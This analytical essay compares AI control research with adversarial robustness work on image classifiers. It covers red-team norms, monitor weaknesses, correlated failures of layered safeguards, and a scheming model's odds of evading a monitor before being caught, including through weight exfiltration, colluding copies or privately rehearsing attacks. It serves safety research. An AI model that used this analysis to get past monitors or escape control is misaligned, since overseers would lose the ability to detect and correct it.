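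Christiano later proposed a project to Redwood Research, the nonprofit laboratory that went on to develop AI control. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the result. A language model suggested the next sentence of a story, and a classifier had to reject any sentence in which a character got hurt. An injury that the classifier missed stood in for a catastrophe. Contractors looked for sentences with injuries it would miss, first by hand and later with a tool that suggested word changes likely to fool it. The researchers then trained the classifier on what the contractors found.

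This training raised the average time a contractor needed to find a failure from 20 to 44 minutes by hand, and from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool. It made no measurable difference on ordinary story text, where every version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injuries. The final filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. That mattered little in this task, because the language model could try again and human raters liked the filtered sentences about as much as the unfiltered ones.

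The 26-minute figure depended on who was attacking. The contractors' successes against the final classifier were mostly borderline, such as a sentence implying that a character's father had already died. When the researchers used the same tool themselves, they found more blatant injuries, partly because they searched differently. In a retrospective later in 2022, Redwood wrote that the project had fallen well short of its aim of a system that never failed.

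Ziegler and colleagues cite the 2018 contest for the idea of an attacker who can make unlimited changes. They also cite Uesato and colleagues' paper on the dangers of weak attacks, including where they call for stronger attacks on their own classifier. Jonathan Uesato had commented on the contest paper and read a draft of Ziegler and colleagues' paper. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood's first paper on AI control with Shlegeris and two others in December 2023, also read a draft. Shlegeris therefore knew at least some of the literature on broken defenses before the control paper appeared, and Greenblatt very probably did too.

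By then, the literature on adversarial examples had also reached the wider alignment debate. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, published by the research group FAR.AI in March 2023, points out that many alignment plans use a helper model to train or check a more powerful one. If the powerful model can fool the helper, the plan fails. FAR.AI's researchers knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. They had trained an opponent that beat a superhuman Go program in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computation that went into training the program. They estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve the problem before AI transforms the world, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. They also warned against relying on the secrecy of the helper's workings, which is close to Kerckhoffs's principle.

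Carlini's talk warning alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, is the most direct link between the fields. But it came in July 2024, seven months after Redwood's first control paper, so control researchers can't have got their first norms from it. Carlini also didn't try to teach testing norms in the talk, explaining that the guidance on them ran to fifty pages and only eight minutes were left.

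Carlini advised the audience not to choose a problem that required solving adversarial examples along the way. Carlini could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, but doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model.

A year earlier, Carlini's team had carried one testing norm over to language models in *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?* They wanted to know whether an attack had failed because the model's safety training worked or because the attack was bad. They built test problems that they could solve by brute force and checked whether the attack solved them too. This is the same idea as planting an adversarial example in an image model.

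### The eight norms

The conclusions below are based mainly on the safety-case framework and Google DeepMind's research agenda, both of which cover control as one of several topics.

| Norm | Verdict | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| A stated threat model | Common source | Both fields took threat modeling from computer security |
| An attacker who knows the defense | Borrowed in one paper, independent elsewhere | Other control work justifies it as a safety margin |
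| An attacker who moves last | Independent | Each change to the safeguards starts a new round of attacks |
| No artificial limit on attacker effort | Independent, and altered | Red teams may keep trying, but a real model may get caught |
| Reporting the cost to normal performance | Independent, with a link through Redwood | Control researchers measure usefulness as well as safety |
| Checking the attacker's strength | Independent, with a link through Redwood | The framework requires a red team stronger than the model |
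| Release for outside attack | Taken up only in part | Invited outsiders attack, and the details stay secret |
| A standard attack suite | Undetermined | The framework calls for attacks fitted to each deployment |

The threat model is the clearest example of a norm that AI control and research on adversarial examples both took from computer security. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, DeepMind's agenda, credits computer security with much of its thinking on control. It treats the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who may be working for somebody else, and adopts measures that companies already use against such people, including access control, logging and audits. The practice of describing an image attacker by goals, knowledge and capabilities also comes from computer security.

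The safety-case framework starts from outcomes. Its threat is scheming, which means that a model secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It lists seven ways this could do harm, from deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities to sabotaging military systems, and names an unacceptable outcome for each. It then splits the risk into three factors:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{can scheme})\times P(\text{will scheme}\mid\text{can scheme})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{will scheme})$$

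Control measures are meant to reduce the last factor, which is what a control evaluation estimates. The framework also draws on older work about safety arguments for critical software, so computer security isn't the only source.

AI control explicitly borrowed only one of these norms, the assumption that the attacker knows the defense. In an October 2025 control paper, Terekhov and colleagues cite the 2019 and 2020 papers on evaluating image defenses as sources for this assumption, known as Kerckhoffs's principle.

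Elsewhere, control researchers let the attacker know the defense for a different reason. The DeepMind agenda describes control evaluations as an extension of tests against malicious users. For those tests, it suggests giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards, or loosening their thresholds, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. The safety-case framework likewise lists inside knowledge, such as knowledge of a company's security protocols, among a red team's advantages over the model.

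Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that real attackers will find out how a defense works, so the informed attacker is the realistic one. In the two control documents, the informed attacker is meant to be stronger than the real one, and the difference is a safety margin. Under the framework, developers should therefore keep the details of their safeguards from the deployed model. But the margin disappears if the model learns those details anyway, and a developer who relied on the margin may not notice.

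### The order of moves and the attacker's effort

In the framework's version of a control evaluation, the blue team describes its safeguards and argues that they are sufficient. The red team then names a safety property it thinks the model could violate and proposes an attack and a way to measure whether it works. A judge decides whether the violation would be serious, whether the test would detect it, and whether the attack is fair. If the attack shows that the safeguards are insufficient, the blue team changes them and a new round begins. The process ends when the red team has no more proposals that the judge accepts, and the red team can reopen it even after deployment.

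So the attacker moves last, as in a good test of an image defense. The framework calls this a "builder-breaker" process and credits earlier work on control. By the test above, control researchers reached the norm independently, though Christiano had used a similar builder-breaker game in alignment theory in 2021.

A blue team that keeps patching until the red team gives up can end up with safeguards that stop only that red team. Athalye and colleagues had warned designers of image defenses about the same problem. The framework proposes two remedies that the image guides don't have. The company could pay the blue team more if it needs fewer rounds, and it could withhold some details of successful attacks from the blue team. The DeepMind agenda has a related rule for training: check a model with different tools from those used to train it, because the model may have learned only to behave badly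 in ways the training tools can't detect, rather than to behave well.

Control researchers kept half of the norm on the attacker's effort. A red team may try an attack, see why it failed and try another, which under the framework is one of the red team's main advantages over the model. It may also use search engines and weaker AI models that the company trusts. None of this is meant to imitate what the deployed model can do.

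Control researchers count an attacker's successes differently from researchers who work on image robustness. In most robustness work, a defense fails if an attacker ever gets through, even after many attempts with a low success rate. Redwood Research's researchers knew this norm and deliberately changed it. Redwood has argued that robustness research makes things much easier for the attacker than real control settings do, because a deployed model that tries to jailbreak its monitor and fails may get caught. Redwood presents this as a reason why control can work despite poor robustness, while agreeing that better robustness would help.

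The change is justified only to the extent that people detect failures. According to a footnote in the safety-case framework, some safeguards replace a suspicious answer with one from a weaker model without alerting a person. With such safeguards, a model could fail many times before anyone noticed, and the older, harsher way of counting would be more accurate.

### Usefulness and the strength of the red team

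The DeepMind agenda explains that control researchers measure how useful a system is under normal conditions as well as how safe it is if the model is misaligned. It cites only control papers for this practice. Control researchers could easily have seen the need for both measurements without help from another field, because a company can make any model safe by never running it, but then gets no benefit from it.

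Still, Redwood had measured both things before. Ziegler and colleagues define a high-stakes task by two requirements, good average performance and no catastrophic failures, and they set the strictness of their filter according to how much it lowered the quality of the stories. The 2018 contest, which set a minimum of 80% on ordinary pictures, combined the same two requirements. The papers don't show whether the idea passed from one project to the next or arose independently three times.

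The framework's strictest requirement is that the red team be better than the model at getting around the safeguards. By the framework's own account, nobody has a reliable way to show this, and it may never be true for a sufficiently capable model.

In an example from the framework, a company wants to use an AI agent to produce training data but fears that the agent will poison the data. The control evaluation estimates that the attack would succeed at most 0.75% of the time. But a red team's measured success rate is normally a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. It can serve as an upper bound only if the red team's attacks are as good as a real misaligned agent's and no other strategy would work much better. The framework lists both as assumptions that the company must defend.

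Uesato and colleagues' warning about weak attacks leads to the same demand, but the framework doesn't cite it. Shlegeris co-wrote both the framework and the Redwood paper that does cite it, so the missing citation is weaker evidence of independence here than in the other cases. A red-teamer could still arrive at the same worry just by failing to break something.

Researchers can plant an adversarial example to test an image attack, and if the attack misses it, the attack is weak. The DeepMind agenda includes a similar check, but it tests the monitor instead of an attack. Developers make artificial examples of bad behavior by slightly changing real data, then see whether the monitor flags them. A miss shows that the monitor is weak, but catching every planted example doesn't show that a red team was trying its best.

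### Outsiders and standard attacks

The 2018 contest required every defense to be open to all attackers. The two control documents recommend using outsiders but don't call for publishing the defenses. DeepMind's agenda suggests an internal expert team separate from the people who build the safeguards, or external partners, so that attackers and defenders don't share blind spots. The safety-case framework proposes including government AI institutes and specialist organizations in the red team.

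The framework's reason is that finding a flaw can delay a product, which gives a red-teamer who owns shares in the company a motive not to look too hard. The framework suggests basing part of red-teamers' pay on the flaws they find and keeping their pay independent of the company's success. Blue-team members might hold shares, because they should care about what happens years later. Academic designers of image defenses had a similar conflict of interest, but the guides to testing relied on outsiders who had the code rather than on pay incentives.

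Control developers have a good reason not to publish everything. They want to keep a model from learning about its own safeguards and passing that knowledge to other copies of itself. But without uninvited critics, control lacks some of what made the record of broken image-classifier defenses so informative.

It isn't clear whether control researchers have anything like AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks for testing image classifiers. The framework's red team designs attacks for one deployment at a time. The framework recommends regular simulated attacks after deployment, to keep human auditors alert and to catch any decline in the safeguards, but it doesn't propose that different companies run the same ones. A shared suite would also be harder to build for control than for image classifiers. AutoAttack can run on hundreds of models because they all take a picture and return a score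 for each category, while one company's safeguards may be a monitor that reads code and another's a rule about who approves a command.

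## Where the comparison with image defenses holds and where it fails

Most image defenses failed against an attacker who could read the model's weights, try as often as necessary and lose nothing by failing. An AI model that tried to get around its safeguards would usually be in a weaker position. Control researchers hope this will let imperfect safeguards prevent serious harm, but the advantages they rely on vary in strength, and some could disappear at the same time.

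### Access to the safeguard

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said that gradient descent is essentially the only way to make adversarial examples, so anyone who can train a model can attack it. Compiled software has no gradient, so people have to find its bugs one at a time. An AI agent facing a monitor is closer to the position of someone looking for software bugs. The monitor may well be a neural network, but the agent normally can't read its weights, compute its gradients or send it practice messages.

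In the podcast episode *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (Filan, 2024), the two Redwood Research researchers said that a company has no particular reason to tell the agent how the monitoring works. They also said that an agent that wanted to experiment on the monitor would have to disguise its experiments.

The agent may still know more than its developers expect. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* points out that training data may include news reports and papers about a company's safety measures, and that the company may teach the model about its internal software so that it can do its job. The model might guess the rest. Even keeping a safeguard secret may not protect it much. The automated search that beat MELON, a prompt-injection defense, usually succeeded even without knowing how MELON worked, though it could make hundreds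 of queries.

A more serious reply is that training can search for a monitor's mistakes. Suppose a company rewards a model whenever the monitor approves of its work. Over thousands of steps, training then shifts the model toward producing whatever the monitor approves, including bad work approved by mistake. The model needn't plan anything or even know that the monitor exists. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that the adversary here may be a "relatively stupid optimization process", but this process gets the many tries that a deployed agent lacks.

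The same analysis rates the risk as high where one model's judgment trains another and lower where a tool only checks a finished model. Some pressure reaches those checks too, because companies react to the results. Suppose a check wrongly passes 5% of bad models, and a company keeps producing bad models and retraining until one passes. The chance that at least one of the first 20 passes is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%.$$

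Limited access is therefore a real advantage for a monitor that the company keeps out of training, but a much smaller one if the monitor's verdicts influence which model the company ends up with.

### The cost of a failed attempt

A failed attack on an image classifier costs a little computing time. A model that fails to get past its safeguards may get caught. Suppose a monitor catches each harmful attempt half the time, independently of the others. A model that needs ten uncaught attempts in a row then has a chance of

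$$0.5^{10}\approx 0.1\%.$$

Slow sabotage of a long research project might need that many successes. But if one success is enough, as it might be for a model that copies its own weights to an outside server, the chance is 50%.

Many attempts will neither succeed nor attract attention. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$ and someone catches it with probability $c$, and the model keeps trying until one or the other happens, then

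$$P(\text{success before a catch})=\frac{s}{s+c}.$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 9% chance of being caught, the model succeeds before it is caught 10% of the time. Image attackers have no chance of being caught, so they will eventually succeed if they keep trying.

Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* counts catching a model in the act as a win for the defenders, because people then have clear evidence of a serious problem and are much more likely to shut the model down. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* calls the simplest version of this the catch-then-shut-down plan. Greenblatt told Filan that developers could also learn from the attempt, for example by letting the model continue in a sealed copy of its environment, as if it had escaped, and watching what it did.

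The calculation assumes that the model gets no more attempts once it is caught. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* considers developers who knowingly keep using a model that has tried to subvert its safeguards. If the company in the example above kept using the model without fixing anything and stopped only at the tenth catch, the model's chance of succeeding before then would rise from 10% to 65%.

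It also assumes that catches are independent. A monitor that catches half of all attempts might have a 50% chance of catching each one, or it might always catch some kinds of attempt and never catch others. In the second case, the chance that a model succeeds ten times in a row could be as high as 50% instead of 0.1%, because the model might keep using a kind that the monitor always misses.

*Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* draws a similar distinction from ordinary computer security. A website's defenses against its users have to work automatically, however often users try to break them. The company's engineers need broad access, but there are fewer of them, and the company can fire an engineer it catches misbehaving. AI agents doing engineering work would need the same broad access and, like users, could greatly outnumber the people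 watching them.

Firing also works differently for copies of one model. A reader commented on that post that a company with 100 developers can dismiss one and lose about 1% of its workforce, while any remedy for a misbehaving model affects all 100 of its copies. Catching one copy could therefore lead the company to stop every copy at once, which no company can do with human insiders. But the company would lose the work of all 100 copies, so it has a strong reason to call the incident a glitch.

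### Whether weak safeguards add up to a strong one

Companies usually use several safeguards together because, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues, no single technique guarantees enough safety. Suppose there are three, and harmful actions get past each one 10% of the time. If the safeguards fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of harmful actions get past all three. If they fail on the same actions, 10% do, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. For two safeguards with failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share that gets past both is

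$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. At 10% each, a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, compared with 1% if they are independent.

Safeguards can fail together even when nobody is attacking them. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested combinations of safeguards on 560 agent actions that should be blocked. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% would together have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%. A set of 174 fixed rules combined with one AI judge missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. Improving one safeguard also didn't always improve the combination. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own misses by a fifth, but caught nothing new when the rules were combined with three judges.

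Combining AI judges may become less useful as models improve. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), programs written by different AI models fail the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent, and models' errors grow more correlated as the models become more capable.

Yang's figures are for a fixed set of actions, and Yang stresses that they don't describe a worst case. An attacker looks for inputs on which every layer fails. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) combined three detectors of altered images, each already known to be weak, and flagged an image if any of the three did. Fooling the undefended CIFAR-10 network took an average ℓ2 change of 0.11. Fooling the network and all three detectors took a change of 0.18, which is about 60% larger but still invisible to people.

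They also made pictures to fool one detector and tried them on the others.

| Pictures made to fool | Fooled the picture detector | Fooled the inner-layer detector | Fooled the density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on whole pictures | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Detector reading the network's inner layers | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Detector measuring how typical the last layer looks | 21% | 18% | 100% |

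He and colleagues think this overlap helps explain why the combination was weak. It can't be the only reason, because only about a fifth of the pictures made to fool the density detector also fooled either of the other two. The attack on the combination didn't need overlap, since it used the gradients of all three detectors to search for a picture that fooled all three at once.

*ATHENA* (2020) argues that weak defenses can complement one another if they are numerous and varied enough, because different image transformations stop different attacks. This is a good reason to expect a large set of defenses to handle a mixture of existing attacks, but a weaker reason to expect the set to stop an attack on all of them at once, like the one that defeated the ensemble-diversity defense.

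The closest test for language models is *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026). It distinguishes three questions people might mean when they ask whether safeguards are diverse: whether separate attacks on two safeguards succeed for the same harmful requests, whether a single prompt gets past both, and how often an attacker beats the assembled system. A company needs the answer to the third question, and answering the first two doesn't provide it.

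Researchers put seven safeguards around a small open model and ran an automated jailbreak search three times on 100 harmful requests. The search succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard. A guard model, a separate network trained to recognize harmful text, cut that to 3%, but none of the other six safeguards brought it below 65% on its own. When those six were tested separately, the search beat all of them on 47% of requests. It succeeded on 57% when they were combined, so the separate tests had made the combination look safer than it was.

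Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this gap to interactions between the layers, but chance may explain much of it. Their attack is partly random, and two runs against the undefended model didn't succeed on exactly the same requests (the correlation was 0.62). By the formula above, both runs would succeed on only

$$0.74^2+0.62\times0.74\times0.26\approx 67\%$$

of requests, compared with 74% for each run alone. So an evaluator who counts only the requests that succeed in every separate test will find some protection even where there are no safeguards. A pair of filters that did almost nothing shows the same pattern, with a prediction of 65% and a measured rate of 72%.

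The assembled system also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% predicted from separate tests. The guard model's good result depended on the attacker. A different automated attacker, with about a thirtieth of the search effort, got past it 19% of the time instead of 3%. These tests covered jailbreaks of two small models from 2023, so the exact rates won't carry over to control, although the dependence on the attacker probably will.

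Layered defenses should help AI control more than they helped image classifiers. The attacker in the 2017 experiment could target all three detectors at once because it had all their gradients. A deployed model may lack information about which layers exist, and each layer is another chance to catch it. But multiplying the layers' separate failure rates to estimate the overall failure rate isn't justified unless someone has attacked the whole system. Yang's results suggest combining different kinds of safeguard, such as fixed rules and an AI monitor, before adding a second monitor of the same kind.

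### Whether the red team is a good stand-in

Rando and colleagues write that automated attacks on image classifiers outperformed people and consistently found the worst case. This somewhat overstates their record, since many published attacks missed the worst case. But a well-run search can come very close, as it did for the RobustBench model whose measured and proved accuracy nearly match. No comparable search exists for text, where Rando and colleagues say human attackers still do better.

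A red team in a control evaluation also stands in for the model. Filan asked why people should be able to match an AI that may be smarter than they are. Greenblatt and Shlegeris replied that the red team is a whole research group that knows the safeguards, takes notes, runs experiments and tries again after each failure, while the model has to succeed the first time. They also want the team to work as cryptographers do, looking for the best plan any AI could follow instead of guessing how a hostile AI would think.

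Repeated attempts can make up for a lot, but they won't help the team find a weakness that depends on an idea none of its members would ever have. Greenblatt also said the team's advantage shrinks if models can reason at length in ways people can't read. In April 2024, Greenblatt thought it about 60% likely that models would come to do much more of this.

The red team can also be too strong. Redwood Research says that control experiments often assume the model is always trying to subvert its safeguards, knows exactly what they are and coordinates perfectly with its other copies. In one project, the researchers needed specialized hardware to calculate the model's best strategy, and Redwood calls it "basically absurd" to think that the model could do this in its head. Redwood also warns that if a red team uses automated search to find adversarial inputs and then teaches them to the model, the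 resulting attacker might be far more capable than a real one.

A badly run attack on an image defense could only make the defense look too strong, but a control evaluation can also make a safeguard look too weak. Using an unrealistically strong red team is the safer mistake, but it may lead a company to reject a cheap safeguard that would have worked. For example, using one copy of an untrusted model to monitor another may work well as long as the copies don't collude. The post's author thinks that about half of control research should keep the pessimistic assumptions. An evaluation that is too pessimistic today can also become too optimistic if it isn't repeated, because a red team that outclasses this year's model may be weaker than next year's.

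### How much a safeguard has to achieve

Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure, and control researchers usually ask for less. In Redwood's first control experiments, the model sometimes wrote hidden flaws that got past every safeguard. Redwood Research explains that the researchers didn't conclude from this that "safety is zero". They measured how often it happened and used that rate as a cautious estimate of the risk. For a set $\Pi$ of strategies that the model is able to carry out, the quantity of interest is roughly

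$$\text{risk}=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ P(\text{serious harm before a catch}\mid\pi).$$

Evaluating AI control still means finding the worst case, as it does for image defenses, but only among strategies within one model's abilities, and each strategy is judged by its average result. Suppose one harmful action in 10,000 would get past every safeguard. The defense would be considered broken by the standard used for images. In control, the risk from one attempt is 0.01% if the model can't tell which action would get through, and close to 100% if it can.

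This matters for Carlini's advice to alignment researchers in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, which was to avoid any problem that is a "strict superset" of the adversarial-example problem, meaning one that contains it. Carlini added that researchers may have made the image problem too hard by giving the attacker complete access to the model.

Control faces the adversarial-example problem if its safety argument needs a monitor that judges every possible message correctly. The problem would then be harder than it is for images, because the attacker writes the message and no epsilon limits what it may contain. Control avoids the problem if the argument needs only a low chance that a particular model, in a particular job, finds one of the monitor's mistakes before people catch it. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI similarly called for fault-tolerant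 methods, which keep working even though some of their AI systems are exploitable. Limited permissions, human audits and a readiness to shut the model down can all provide this tolerance.

AI control has an advantage over image defenses when the model has limited access to its safeguards, risks being caught if an attempt fails, and must get past several layers. All three advantages depend on keeping the model from practicing. A model that could accurately predict how its safeguards would react could privately test as many ideas as it liked, without risking being caught, and look for an action that got past every layer. It would then have most of what the image attackers had. Because the three advantages would shrink together, a developer shouldn't count them as separate reasons for confidence.

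A narrower claim can also be harder to check. Rando and colleagues consider the view that complicated systems of safeguards may be good enough if they make failures rare. They accept that such systems have protected users, but argue that complexity and secrecy keep outsiders from testing them properly, and that rare failures matter more as models become more capable. Carlini has similar doubts about testing text defenses. An attacker has far fewer options in a prompt than in an image with a million continuously adjustable color values, so defending a language model may be easier, even if nobody can confirm that it is.

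Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Greenblatt told Filan that with control in place and no sign of serious misalignment, the existential risk from using dangerously capable models would be nearer 5% than 1%. Greenblatt called that a substantial improvement on doing nothing, but also "a pretty big number". Such an estimate covers only models of roughly that ability. Redwood Research expects later systems to be far more capable than the ones its control work addresses, and a low failure rate against today's models gives no assurance about those later systems.
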